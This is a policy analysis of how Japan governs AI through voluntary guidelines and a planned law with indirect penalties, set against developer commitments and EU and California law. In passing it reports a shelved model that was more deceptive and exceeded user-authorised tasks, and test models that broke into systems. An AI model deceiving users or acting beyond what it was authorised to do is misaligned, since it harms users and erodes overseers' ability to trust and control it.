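Most soft law programmes on AI don't mention how they will be enforced or implemented. *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Gutierrez and Marchant, 2021) catalogued 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, and a little under a third mentioned any mechanism for either. The catalogue ends before ChatGPT's release. It also covers only what the documents say, so it misses pressure that comes from elsewhere.

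Supporters of Japan's voluntary government guidelines say companies there face considerable outside pressure to follow them. Yoshinaga (2025) argues in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* that companies tend to comply because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support, or stricter regulation later. Large companies often sit on the panels that write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result.

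This account fits SoftBank, which has a seat on MIC's panel and builds the guidelines into its internal audits. It fits the survey less well, because 46 percent of a favourable sample had used the guidelines at least once, and that share should be higher if companies generally complied. Small companies have no seat on a panel and little public reputation to lose. Yoshinaga accepts that the model depends on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail.

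The guidelines carry more force in government purchasing. The Digital Agency's rules for buying and using generative AI, first issued in May 2025, apply the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business throughout government procurement and contracting, according to Yoshinaga. Under the June 2026 revision, described in Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*, each ministry has a Chief AI Officer who must assess the risk of a planned system. If the system is likely to be high-risk, the officer reports it to an expert board, along with the planned safeguards and quality checks. A supplier that wants the contract therefore has a commercial reason to prepare good answers about risks and safeguards.

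The Digital Agency can also add to these rules before the ministries revise the guidelines. In October 2026 it presented a draft expansion that covers AI agents, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Under the draft, officials would confirm actions that can't be undone, such as sending money. But procurement rules apply only to systems the government buys.

Governments can make following voluntary guidelines a condition of receiving subsidies. The agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and data contracts aim to protect farmers' know-how. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that when farmers or cooperatives use government subsidies to adopt smart farming equipment, the service contract must comply with these guidelines. A supplier can refuse, but it then loses every customer who needs the subsidy. The method could work for other kinds of AI that the government subsidises, but it would put no pressure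 on a developer that neither takes public money nor sells to people who do.

Liability could put pressure on a much wider range of companies. If courts treat the guidelines as a measure of reasonable care, as members of MIC's panel expect, a company that ignored them will have to explain why. The threat is most useful where harm is local and traceable, as in a car accident. It is weaker when an attacker uses an open model to break into a hospital's computers, because the hospital may never learn which model was used, and the developer may be abroad. Even a successful lawsuit usually comes years after the harm.

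Private contracts can work sooner, because a customer can demand safeguards before paying. METI's contract checklist helps companies decide what to ask for. Yet only one of the 32 users in the 2024 survey had cited the guidelines in contracts or quality agreements with outsiders. The company that worried about being at a disadvantage also said getting developers and customers to do their share took considerable effort. By 2025 some respondents reported using the guidelines to review contracts, but MIC published examples without a count.

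Certification may spare customers some of that effort. In 2026 ASPIC, an association of Japanese cloud providers, set up a certification scheme for services that include generative AI. An outside reviewer confirms that the provider has disclosed facts that customers can't easily see, such as which model the service runs on and whether the provider trains AI on their data. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that ASPIC based the scheme mainly on the guidelines. ASPIC has certified 336 services under its older disclosure schemes, which began in 2008, so it has experience persuading companies to take part. But confirming that a provider has disclosed something is much easier than confirming that its AI is safe.

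All these routes work best on companies that want something from the Japanese government or Japanese customers. The developers of the most capable models are mostly foreign and have customers worldwide, so their voluntary promises are a better guide to how they behave.

### How AI developers have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and marking AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Companies scored a point for each indicator they had met, according to their own public documents up to the end of 2024.

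The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to show results. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company may do more than it publishes. This is most likely for security, because describing defences in detail can help a thief. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything either, since companies may already have been doing the same things. The White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance, so the public can't tell whether a company that discloses little is keeping its promises.

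Companies promised more in the commitments they signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025, at least seven months after the summit.

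In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising, since those industries have had decades of practice. But a company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of the companies could have promised far more by adopting commitments others had already made.

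Two findings bear directly on capability jumps. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their frameworks concentrate on known ones, such as hacking and biological weapons. The frameworks therefore resemble METI's inner loop, which leaves the goals fixed.

Some companies' commitments also became weaker or less specific when they revised their frameworks, often without a clear justification. The flexibility that lets a company tighten its framework within a week of a surprising test result also lets it loosen the framework just as quickly when a competitor pulls ahead. Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards slip across the industry. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has made a sensible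 update or a retreat from its commitments.

Japan's own contribution, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, relies on developers of advanced AI to report how they manage risks. They answer a common set of questions, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. The framework does not score the answers, and a well-written one can describe a weak safety programme. When MIC and METI updated their guidelines in March 2026, they added the number of participating organisations and comments from them, neither of which shows how those organisations behave. The process was also not well known among ordinary Japanese companies at first. In MIC's 2024 survey, 29 of 80 respondents had heard of its principles for developers.

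### A withheld model and an accord with deadlines

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

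The decision is good evidence that a frontier developer can act on a problem before it reaches the public. One company noticed the problem, decided what to do and acted before release, so the response lag for the public was effectively zero, which no guideline regime could match from outside the company.

The delay is weaker evidence that voluntary rules are enough. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests, and could have changed either. It may also have had a legal incentive to comply, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay as well, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. A harder test would be a model that is dangerous because it does its job well, such as one that finds software flaws better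 than any competitor. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, adds outside pressure and deadlines. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

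These commitments avoid some of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in those of 2023. They apply to a few named companies, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a set date. The first deadline is 93 days after the signing, so the companies should act in less time than Japan's ministries took to write version 1.2. But an auditor's usefulness depends on its access, its independence and the standard it applies, and that standard is due a month after companies must hire their auditors. The first deadline is still weeks away, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will do what they agreed to.

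Another limit is that the accord covers only six companies. Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, is not one of them, so careful behaviour by the leaders can help only until open models catch up.

Neither case provides much evidence about the thousands of businesses that only use AI. A government can negotiate with six developers individually, and journalists will notice if one of them breaks its word. Nobody watches a retailer or a town hall that closely, and neither has a team that can test a model. A retailer that has never read the guidelines relies mostly on the safeguards that the developer and provider built into the product before selling it.

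## How did Japan respond to the jump in AI hacking ability in 2026?

Japan revised its national AI plan about three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and outlined a law with penalties almost eight months after the announcement. At the start of December 2026, the text of the AI Guidelines for Business and the AI Promotion Act had not changed since April, when the model first completed a simulated network attack that earlier models could not.

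The ministries had published version 1.2 of the guidelines only a week before the announcement, so 2026 is a hard test of the regime. The table gives times in days since the announcement.

| Date | Event | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | Ministries publish version 1.2 of the guidelines | −7 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 19 May | Ruling party publishes its AI white paper | 42 |
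| By 21 June | Government releases a draft revision of the AI Basic Plan | 75 at most |
| 14 July | Cabinet adopts the revised plan | 98 |
| August | Experts begin reviewing the guidelines' list of AI risks | 116 to 146 |
| 1–16 October | Companies and other bodies report 830 data breaches | 177 to 192 |
| 28 October | Working group on the law meets for the first time | 204 |
| 30 October | MIC's panel starts work on the next guidelines | 206 |
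| 27 November | Government panel outlines a bill to amend the law | 234 |
| Late March 2027 (planned) | Ministries publish the next guidelines | About 350 |

### A new plan by July

In December 2025, Japan's government adopted its first AI Basic Plan, which sets the direction of government policy under the AI Promotion Act. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government reopened the plan about six months later because the technology was advancing so quickly. In the June draft, the government warned of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with Mythos in mind, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers.

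Officials had therefore noticed the new danger by June at the latest, and they were willing to break their own timetable to respond to it. But a plan of this kind directs ministries and places no duties on companies. Its main response, cooperation with developers, also depended on the developers' agreement.

The speed came partly from a very short consultation. In its *Comments on the Draft AI Basic Plan* (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected to a comment period of less than a week and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the AI headquarters' December 2025 guidelines. The consultation was optional, so the government broke no rule, but companies had little time to work out how the plan would affect them.

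Security was also only a small part of the government's message that summer. The Cabinet Office's July presentation, *Current State of AI Policy* (2026), opens with four messages, all about using AI more widely or preparing workers and data for that. In May, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had tried to move away from the choice between promoting AI and controlling it. One heading in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) calls for a shift from debating how strict regulation should be to "designing trust".

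The plan has since returned to a regular schedule. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Panel Presents Draft Picture of 2030* (2026), the government expects to produce version 3.0 around June 2027.

Work on the guidelines resumed in August, when a separate group of experts began to review the guidelines' list of AI risks. The group had met three times by 26 October, moving from a draft list to a draft classification. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Working Group on AI Risks Moves Towards a Classification* (2026), the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which houses Japan's AI Safety Institute, published the minutes but withheld the officials' papers for all three meetings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much attention the group has given to hacking. Still, the ministries' side did more between March and October than the meeting dates of MIC's panel suggest.

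### Breaches rise in October

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) says that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate was more than seven times that of the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

The timing fits the period when open models were likely to match Mythos Preview at hacking. But reports are an imperfect measure of attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file them. An investigator who finds stolen data may also be unable to tell whether the thief used AI. The figures show that Japanese organisations had a serious problem that autumn, but not how much of it came from the jump in AI capability.

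Victims had to repair their own systems. AI developers could help by making their models harder to misuse, but the government had only weak powers over them.

### What Article 16 lets the state do

In November 2023, officials began studying how to make companies follow AI guidelines. A study group on AI regulation first met on 2 August 2024, and the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act just under ten months later, on 28 May 2025. The act came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the act. It passed quickly for a national law, but it was easy to pass because it imposed no penalties.

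The act was mainly meant to get Japan to use more AI. A Cabinet Office summary from November 2025 justifies it on the grounds that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people were uneasy about the technology. The act put the prime minister in charge of an AI headquarters that includes every cabinet minister.

Article 16 contains the state's main powers over companies. The government gathers information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which doing so for improper aims or by improper methods has infringed people's rights or interests. It then gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains that neither article carries a penalty.

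Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and officials ask the developer for its safety tests and records of misuse. They can't compel the developer to answer. They can still warn other hospitals and advise the developer to improve its safeguards, but they may have to write that advice without knowing what went wrong.

Another weakness is that the article's provision on analysing cases covers only infringements that have already happened. It does not cover a model that could break into hospitals but has not yet done so, although officials may still collect general information about such models. The expert report behind the act had recommended that the government investigate when serious harm was likely as well as when it had occurred.

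In November 2026, a government working group disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with an inquiry under Article 16. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that the group's paper names neither the companies nor the inquiry. The refusals may have had nothing to do with hacking, and the companies may have had understandable reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. The refusals are still important evidence about voluntary regulation because the government asked only for information. Companies usually lose less by providing information than by delaying a profitable model or limiting who can use it.

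### Why the 2025 law had no penalties

The AI Strategy Council and the study group set out the reasoning in their *Interim Report* (2025), published that February. They accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce. But they argued that a law that restricts people's rights must define its scope clearly, which takes time and makes the law inflexible, while officials can revise guidelines quickly as technology and international conditions change. They therefore concluded that binding rules should cover only problems companies could not be expected to deal with voluntarily.

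It also argued that Japanese companies generally take care to obey the law, so a new AI rule might make them hold back products that the rule allows. This worry is reasonable for a Japanese manufacturer with a cautious legal department, but it is much less relevant to the frontier developers, which are mostly foreign and were competing hard to release better models.

The report also argued that a legal duty can influence companies even if it carries no penalty, simply because it is in a statute. The refusals under Article 16 are evidence against this, at least for some companies.

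Public opinion gave the government room to regulate AI more strictly. In an international survey that the report cites, 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13 percent thought existing rules were enough to make it safe to use. The experts nevertheless expected existing laws to handle most dangers. Their table of AI risks and the laws that already covered them listed the criminal provisions on computer viruses and unauthorised access for cyberattacks, and "none" for an artificial general intelligence that humans could no longer control.

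The laws listed in the cyberattack entry punish the person who writes the virus or breaks into the network. They do not require the developer of a model to test whether it can do these things, or to make it refuse. This mattered little until a model could complete an attack. The developer's safeguards then became an important defence, but no Japanese law required them.

Under the report, the government was to consider revising the existing framework or creating new rules if new risks emerged that the framework could not handle. The act similarly requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international and social change and to take "necessary measures" where needed. Neither text named a capability or event that would start such a review.

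### A working group with old ideas

The working group on the law, led by University of Tokyo law professor Joji Shishido, met on 28 October 2026. Its seven members included lawyers, technical experts and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the meeting by saying that simply debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer adequate.

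Members were divided on how far to go. According to the minutes, which do not identify speakers, one member said that Article 16 worked in some respects but not in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that sector laws regulate the use of AI but not the development and testing of models. Others warned against using AI law to address every risk, since privacy law and sector rules already covered many of them. They also feared that companies unsure whether the law applied to them would become too cautious.

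The group could build on its members' earlier work. Three had helped write *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI* (2024), a paper on whether frontier models needed legal regulation, prepared for a ruling-party project team. Four members had sat on the bodies that produced the 2025 interim report.

The government had considered such a law too. In May 2024 its AI Strategy Team published *Approach to AI Regulation* (2024), which sorted companies into four groups by whether they developed AI or provided and used it, and by whether the AI was high or low risk. The team thought a law might be needed to supplement the guidelines for developers of high-risk AI. It suggested that the law set out the basic duties and that specialised bodies such as Japan's AI Safety Institute work out the details with industry.

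On 11 November 2026 the working group's officials presented a new four-part scheme based on the AI's capability and the kind of risk. The November papers describe the specified risks as misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
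|---|---|---|
| **AI above a certain capability** | Strong need for binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

A frontier model that can attack a power company's network falls in the top left cell. Existing law and guidelines apply if the same model gives a customer bad tax advice, or if a criminal uses a weak chatbot to write a phishing email. The scheme therefore keeps most of Japan's approach and makes an exception where the possible harm is greatest.

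The scheme assesses one AI at a time, which leaves a gap. A criminal could combine several weaker models with ordinary hacking tools to do what none of the models could do alone. Whether the law would cover this depends on how officials measure capability, which they have not decided.

The officials also proposed regulating companies that provide AI first and considering new rules for those that use it later, since criminal law and sector rules already cover much of what users do. The proposal was more precise by 18 November, when the group considered a draft of its conclusions. The provider at the start of the supply chain would be responsible for safety measures, and the group was wary of imposing the same duties on every company that builds the provider's AI into its own product. It was also considering an exemption for specialised services that carry little risk. This approach would avoid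 a weakness of the guidelines, which expect small firms to interpret broad goals that only the developer may have the expertise to meet.

### How the "indirect" penalty works

The 18 November draft rejects penalties for developing or using AI as such and instead proposes what the group calls an "indirect" penalty, which would apply only after a company has defied the authorities. The procedure would be roughly as follows.

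1. **Safety.** A provider of highly capable AI must take measures against the specified risks. Failing to do so does not lead straight to a penalty.
2. **Reporting.** The provider must report serious harm and answer the government's demands for information. Refusing can lead to a penalty.
3. **Recommendation.** If the safeguards look inadequate, the government recommends improvements.
4. **Order.** If the provider still does too little, the government can order it to act. Disobeying the order can lead to a penalty.

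The draft is inconsistent about the third step. Its list of provisions sets penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order, but its explanation also mentions companies that ignore a recommendation. The bill will have to settle this, because it determines how long a company can resist before it risks a penalty.

The reform would change the law for frontier models from non-binding to binding, but the safety duty would still be goal-based. An indirect penalty suits such a duty because nobody can know in advance exactly which safeguards will count as adequate. Punishing a company immediately for guessing wrong would be harsh, so the government first issues an order telling the company what it wants before any penalty applies.

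The same sequence delays any penalty. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has one week to answer a demand for information, officials take two weeks to study the answer, and the company then has two weeks to follow their recommendation before they issue an order. The first penalty for poor safeguards would be more than five weeks away. That delay may be acceptable for a model on the developer's own servers, but an order would come too late for a model whose weights have already been published.

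At the first meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate penalties when public safety was at stake. They also asked what to do about open models whose developer is unknown. The 18 November draft, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes it, contains no special provision for either issue.

The power to demand information may be more useful than the penalties. The draft calls it "indispensable" that the government can collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur. This power would close the gap in Article 16 for dangerous models that have not yet caused harm, and would help officials notice new capabilities sooner.

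### Reaching companies abroad

The 2025 interim report had argued that any duties should apply to foreign companies, which supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. Otherwise, Japanese developers would face duties that their foreign competitors did not. The working group agreed. Its draft covers a foreign service if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. This condition is meant partly to let companies recognise that the law applies to them.

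Enforcing the guidelines against foreign developers is harder than including those developers in their scope. The interim report suggested working through a foreign company's Japanese branch or representative. This is realistic for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all sent representatives to the working group's hearing. It would do little about a foreign developer that has no office in Japan and lets anyone download its model.

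ITHome's *Japan Considers Penalties for Loss of Control of Frontier AI* (2026), which relays a Kyodo report, adds that the government would still have to work out how to protect Japanese users if the law covers American developers. A provider facing an order might stop serving Japan. Ordinary customers would then lose the service, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against Japanese targets.

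### What the companies asked for

On 11 November, the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three from the United States (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's papers, so the public can judge only part of what the companies told the group.

Anthropic argued that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and supported binding rules only for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed mandatory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, and asked Japan to count a company's reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process towards any legal duty.

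Anthropic's support is notable because the law would bind it, but the company also has a stake in the outcome. It had the highest score when Stelling and colleagues compared developers' safety frameworks, so rules based on such frameworks would probably cost it less than they would cost its competitors. Mutual recognition would save companies and governments time, but if every country relies on the same evaluation, none of them will catch the problems it misses.

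Google advised against a "rigid approach" and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company offers its AI to customers. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to be limited, for example, to incidents that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether its models' weights were open.

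The last request would improve the law, since an exemption for open models would exclude the models that governments can control least after release. The proposed limits on timing and reporting would weaken it. A duty that begins after release can't prevent the publication of dangerous weights. If companies had to report only actual damage in Japan, Japanese regulators would miss many warnings from abroad. They would want to know about cases like the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests, even if every affected system was in another country.

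SB Intuitions, which develops language models in Japan, was most concerned that if the law did not cover services run from abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear more of the burden than their foreign competitors. Some companies had a similar worry about following the guidelines. A law can even out the burden among Japanese companies, but it can do so internationally only if Japan can enforce it abroad. SB Intuitions also asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to take care with trade secrets.

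The draft that followed a week later took up much of this, calling for consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets, less duplicate reporting and coverage of foreign services. Several of these ideas were already in the 2025 interim report, so the overlap does not prove that the companies wrote the policy. The conflict over duties before release is unresolved because the group has not decided which stages of research, development and service the law should regulate.

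### The outline of 27 November

The government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill to amend Japan's AI law on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that the government wants to complete the bill early and submit it to the Diet. ITHome, citing Kyodo, adds that companies would have to report serious accidents and that the bill is also meant to guard against AI that behaves in unintended ways.

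The size of the penalties is uncertain. The 18 November draft gave no figures. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections, but Jiji's report contains none of these details. A fine of that size would mean little to a leading developer, but an inspection or a criminal case against an employee would be harder to ignore.

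The 18 November draft also left open the capability level at which the duties begin, the date of the bill and how far to expand the role of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The capability level matters most. Foreign laws set the threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model, but members of the working group expected the computation needed for a given ability to fall, and some wanted to measure ability directly. The institute already evaluates the safety of AI models, so it could plausibly run the tests, but it would need access to the models before release to do this in time.

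### Was the law faster than the guidelines?

The working group's officials produced draft duties in 14 days, and the government had an outline of the bill in 30. MIC's panel began work on the next guidelines two days after the working group first met, and the ministries plan to publish them about five months later. On those dates alone, law looks much faster than guidance, contrary to what supporters of guidelines expect.

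The comparison is unfair to the guidelines because an outline is an early stage. The ministries already had an outline of new guidance on agents at the panel's first meeting, where they presented their own proposals. After five months they should have a finished text that companies can use, while the government must still draft its bill, get it through the Diet and prepare to enforce it.

| | Guidelines | Law |
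|---|---|---|
| Expert group's first meeting | 30 October 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
| First proposals | 30 October 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| Outline of the whole reform | 30 October 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| Finished text | Late March 2027 (planned) | No date announced |
| Consequence of ignoring it | No legal penalty | Penalties after defiance |

The AI Promotion Act, which passed in late May 2025 and took full effect at the start of September, is a rough guide to the amendment's timing. If the amendment follows the same schedule in 2027, its duties will apply almost 17 months after the Mythos announcement, long after open models are likely to have caught up. The bill could move faster because it amends an existing act and has a narrow purpose, or more slowly because it adds penalties, which give companies more reason to oppose it than they had to oppose the original act.

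The leading developers may start preparing before then, since they took part in the hearing and know broadly what is coming.

The legal response was slow mainly because drafting started late. The government had recognised the danger by June, but at least 129 days passed between the draft plan and the working group's first meeting. The outline then took a month. Officials had discussed a very similar law in 2024, which suggests they could have produced it much sooner once they decided they wanted it.

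The quick drafting meant less scrutiny. The study group behind the 2025 report met seven times, interviewed 15 researchers, companies and other organisations, and invited public comments. The 2026 group heard from six companies at one meeting and held its third meeting by circulating papers. That might be enough for a narrow outline whose ideas experts had already debated for two years, but a bill that sets duties and penalties needs more scrutiny, and the Diet's debate will be the main chance to provide it.

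### Failure or adaptation?

The argument that the regime failed is that the government asked little of companies while the danger was new. The guidelines did not change, and the Basic Plan relied on cooperation. When the government used its only legal means of gathering information, some companies declined. Officials had considered duties for high-risk developers in May 2024 but left them out of the 2025 act. If the act had included them, they could have been in force seven months before the Mythos announcement.

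Defenders of agile governance can answer that it never meant relying on guidelines forever. METI's model always included binding goals and stricter rules for the most serious dangers. The 2025 report included a promise to reconsider the law if the existing framework proved inadequate. The government then tried voluntary cooperation, found that it did not always work, and proposed a binding rule for that part of the problem, which is how METI's outer loop is meant to work.

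The 2025 act made this easier. It created the headquarters and the expert panel that the working group sits under, and Article 16 let officials learn that some companies would not cooperate. Without an AI law, the government might still have been arguing over whether voluntary inquiries were enough. Waiting also let the working group focus on hacking and a few other extreme dangers, whereas a law from 2024 might have regulated far more and still set its capability threshold badly.

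The record supports the claim that Japan's system can correct itself, but gives much less support to the claim that guidelines and voluntary cooperation can protect the public in the meantime. Japan took almost seven months to convene a group on the law, even though the circumstances were relatively favourable. The leading developer had publicly announced the dangerous ability, and government testers in Britain had confirmed it the same month. Officials would have had less reason to begin if the developer had kept the discovery to itself.

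How well the amendment handles the next jump will depend on whether the Diet writes a fixed capability level into the act. If it does, officials may need another amendment when a model becomes dangerous below that level. If the act states the duty and leaves the test to the AI Safety Institute, as the 2024 paper suggested for such details, officials could update the test without returning to the Diet.

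## Is binding law slower, and does it go out of date?

Binding AI law has taken longer than guidelines to take effect, and parts of it are already going out of date, but both problems result in large part from legislators' choices. The European Union took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to having the power to enforce the rules on AI models, including a two-year waiting period that legislators chose. California passed a narrower law for frontier developers in under nine months. Each law has a procedure for updating the threshold that determines which models it covers, but neither threshold appears to have changed yet.

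Critics complain that law arrives late and that it then stays wrong. Collingridge's dilemma makes it hard for a legislature to avoid both faults.

### Five years to an enforceable AI Act

The table counts months from the day the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text, including rules for general-purpose models | 32 |
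| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

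The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, and the negotiators added rules for these models afterwards. Algolia's copy of an interim text numbers the main article on them 52a because it was inserted between two existing articles.

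Japan published its merged guidelines almost 17 months after ChatGPT's release, and the EU's AI Act entered into force not much later, at 20 months, according to the date given by the law firm Cooley. The EU happened to have a suitable bill already in progress, and a legislature starting from nothing would have needed longer. The larger gap opened afterwards, because developers had no duties under the act until 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until 44 months after.

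The longest delays concern duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Paul, Weiss), which postponed these duties by 12 to 16 months. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

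The Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline, which the law firm Garrigues called "the very last minute". Companies that had counted on a postponement were better off than those that had spent money to prepare on time. A coming legal duty gives companies a reason to prepare, which is one of law's main advantages over guidelines, but that reason will weaken if late postponements happen often.

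Some critics wanted the EU to rewrite the duties instead of postponing them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". But the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists at least one substantial change made by the Omnibus, a ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in December 2026. The EU amended its main AI law in about eight months, so the act is less rigid than its reputation.

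The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for capability jumps, kept their original dates. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. National authorities, which must enforce much of the rest of the law, are further behind. *EU AI Regulation Enters the Phase of Real Enforcement* (Gao, 2026) reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

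### Eighty-two days in California

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report on each model they release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the bill as introduced on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September, 265 days later. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

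The main duties passed even faster. State senator Scott Wiener added them on 9 July, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). The governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the bill 82 days later, so a legislature can create new legal duties for AI developers in under 12 weeks. (Japan also moved within months when it wrote drone rules into its aviation law in 2015.)

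Legislators had a head start. Wiener had already written a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a working group he convened had then recommended what a new law should contain. The new bill passed quickly, but it was also modest. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it set no particular standards for what developers disclose. They only had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

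California could have had a binding law for frontier models about a year sooner if Newsom had signed SB 1047, so much of the delay was political. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### A voluntary code for the details

The EU's act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by outside experts in a process run by the Commission's AI Office. This combination of binding law and voluntary guidance is very close to METI's original proposal, but Japan adopted only the non-binding half for AI.

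DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories to the code must assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give these jobs enough staff, money and computing power.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the act. The law firm Covington (2025) adds that signing creates no legal presumption that a company complies. A company that refuses to sign must demonstrate compliance in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. Meta still refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, quoted by ITPro, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of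 the AI Act". Meta must nevertheless meet the act's legal duties, whereas a company that rejects Japan's guidelines has no such duties.

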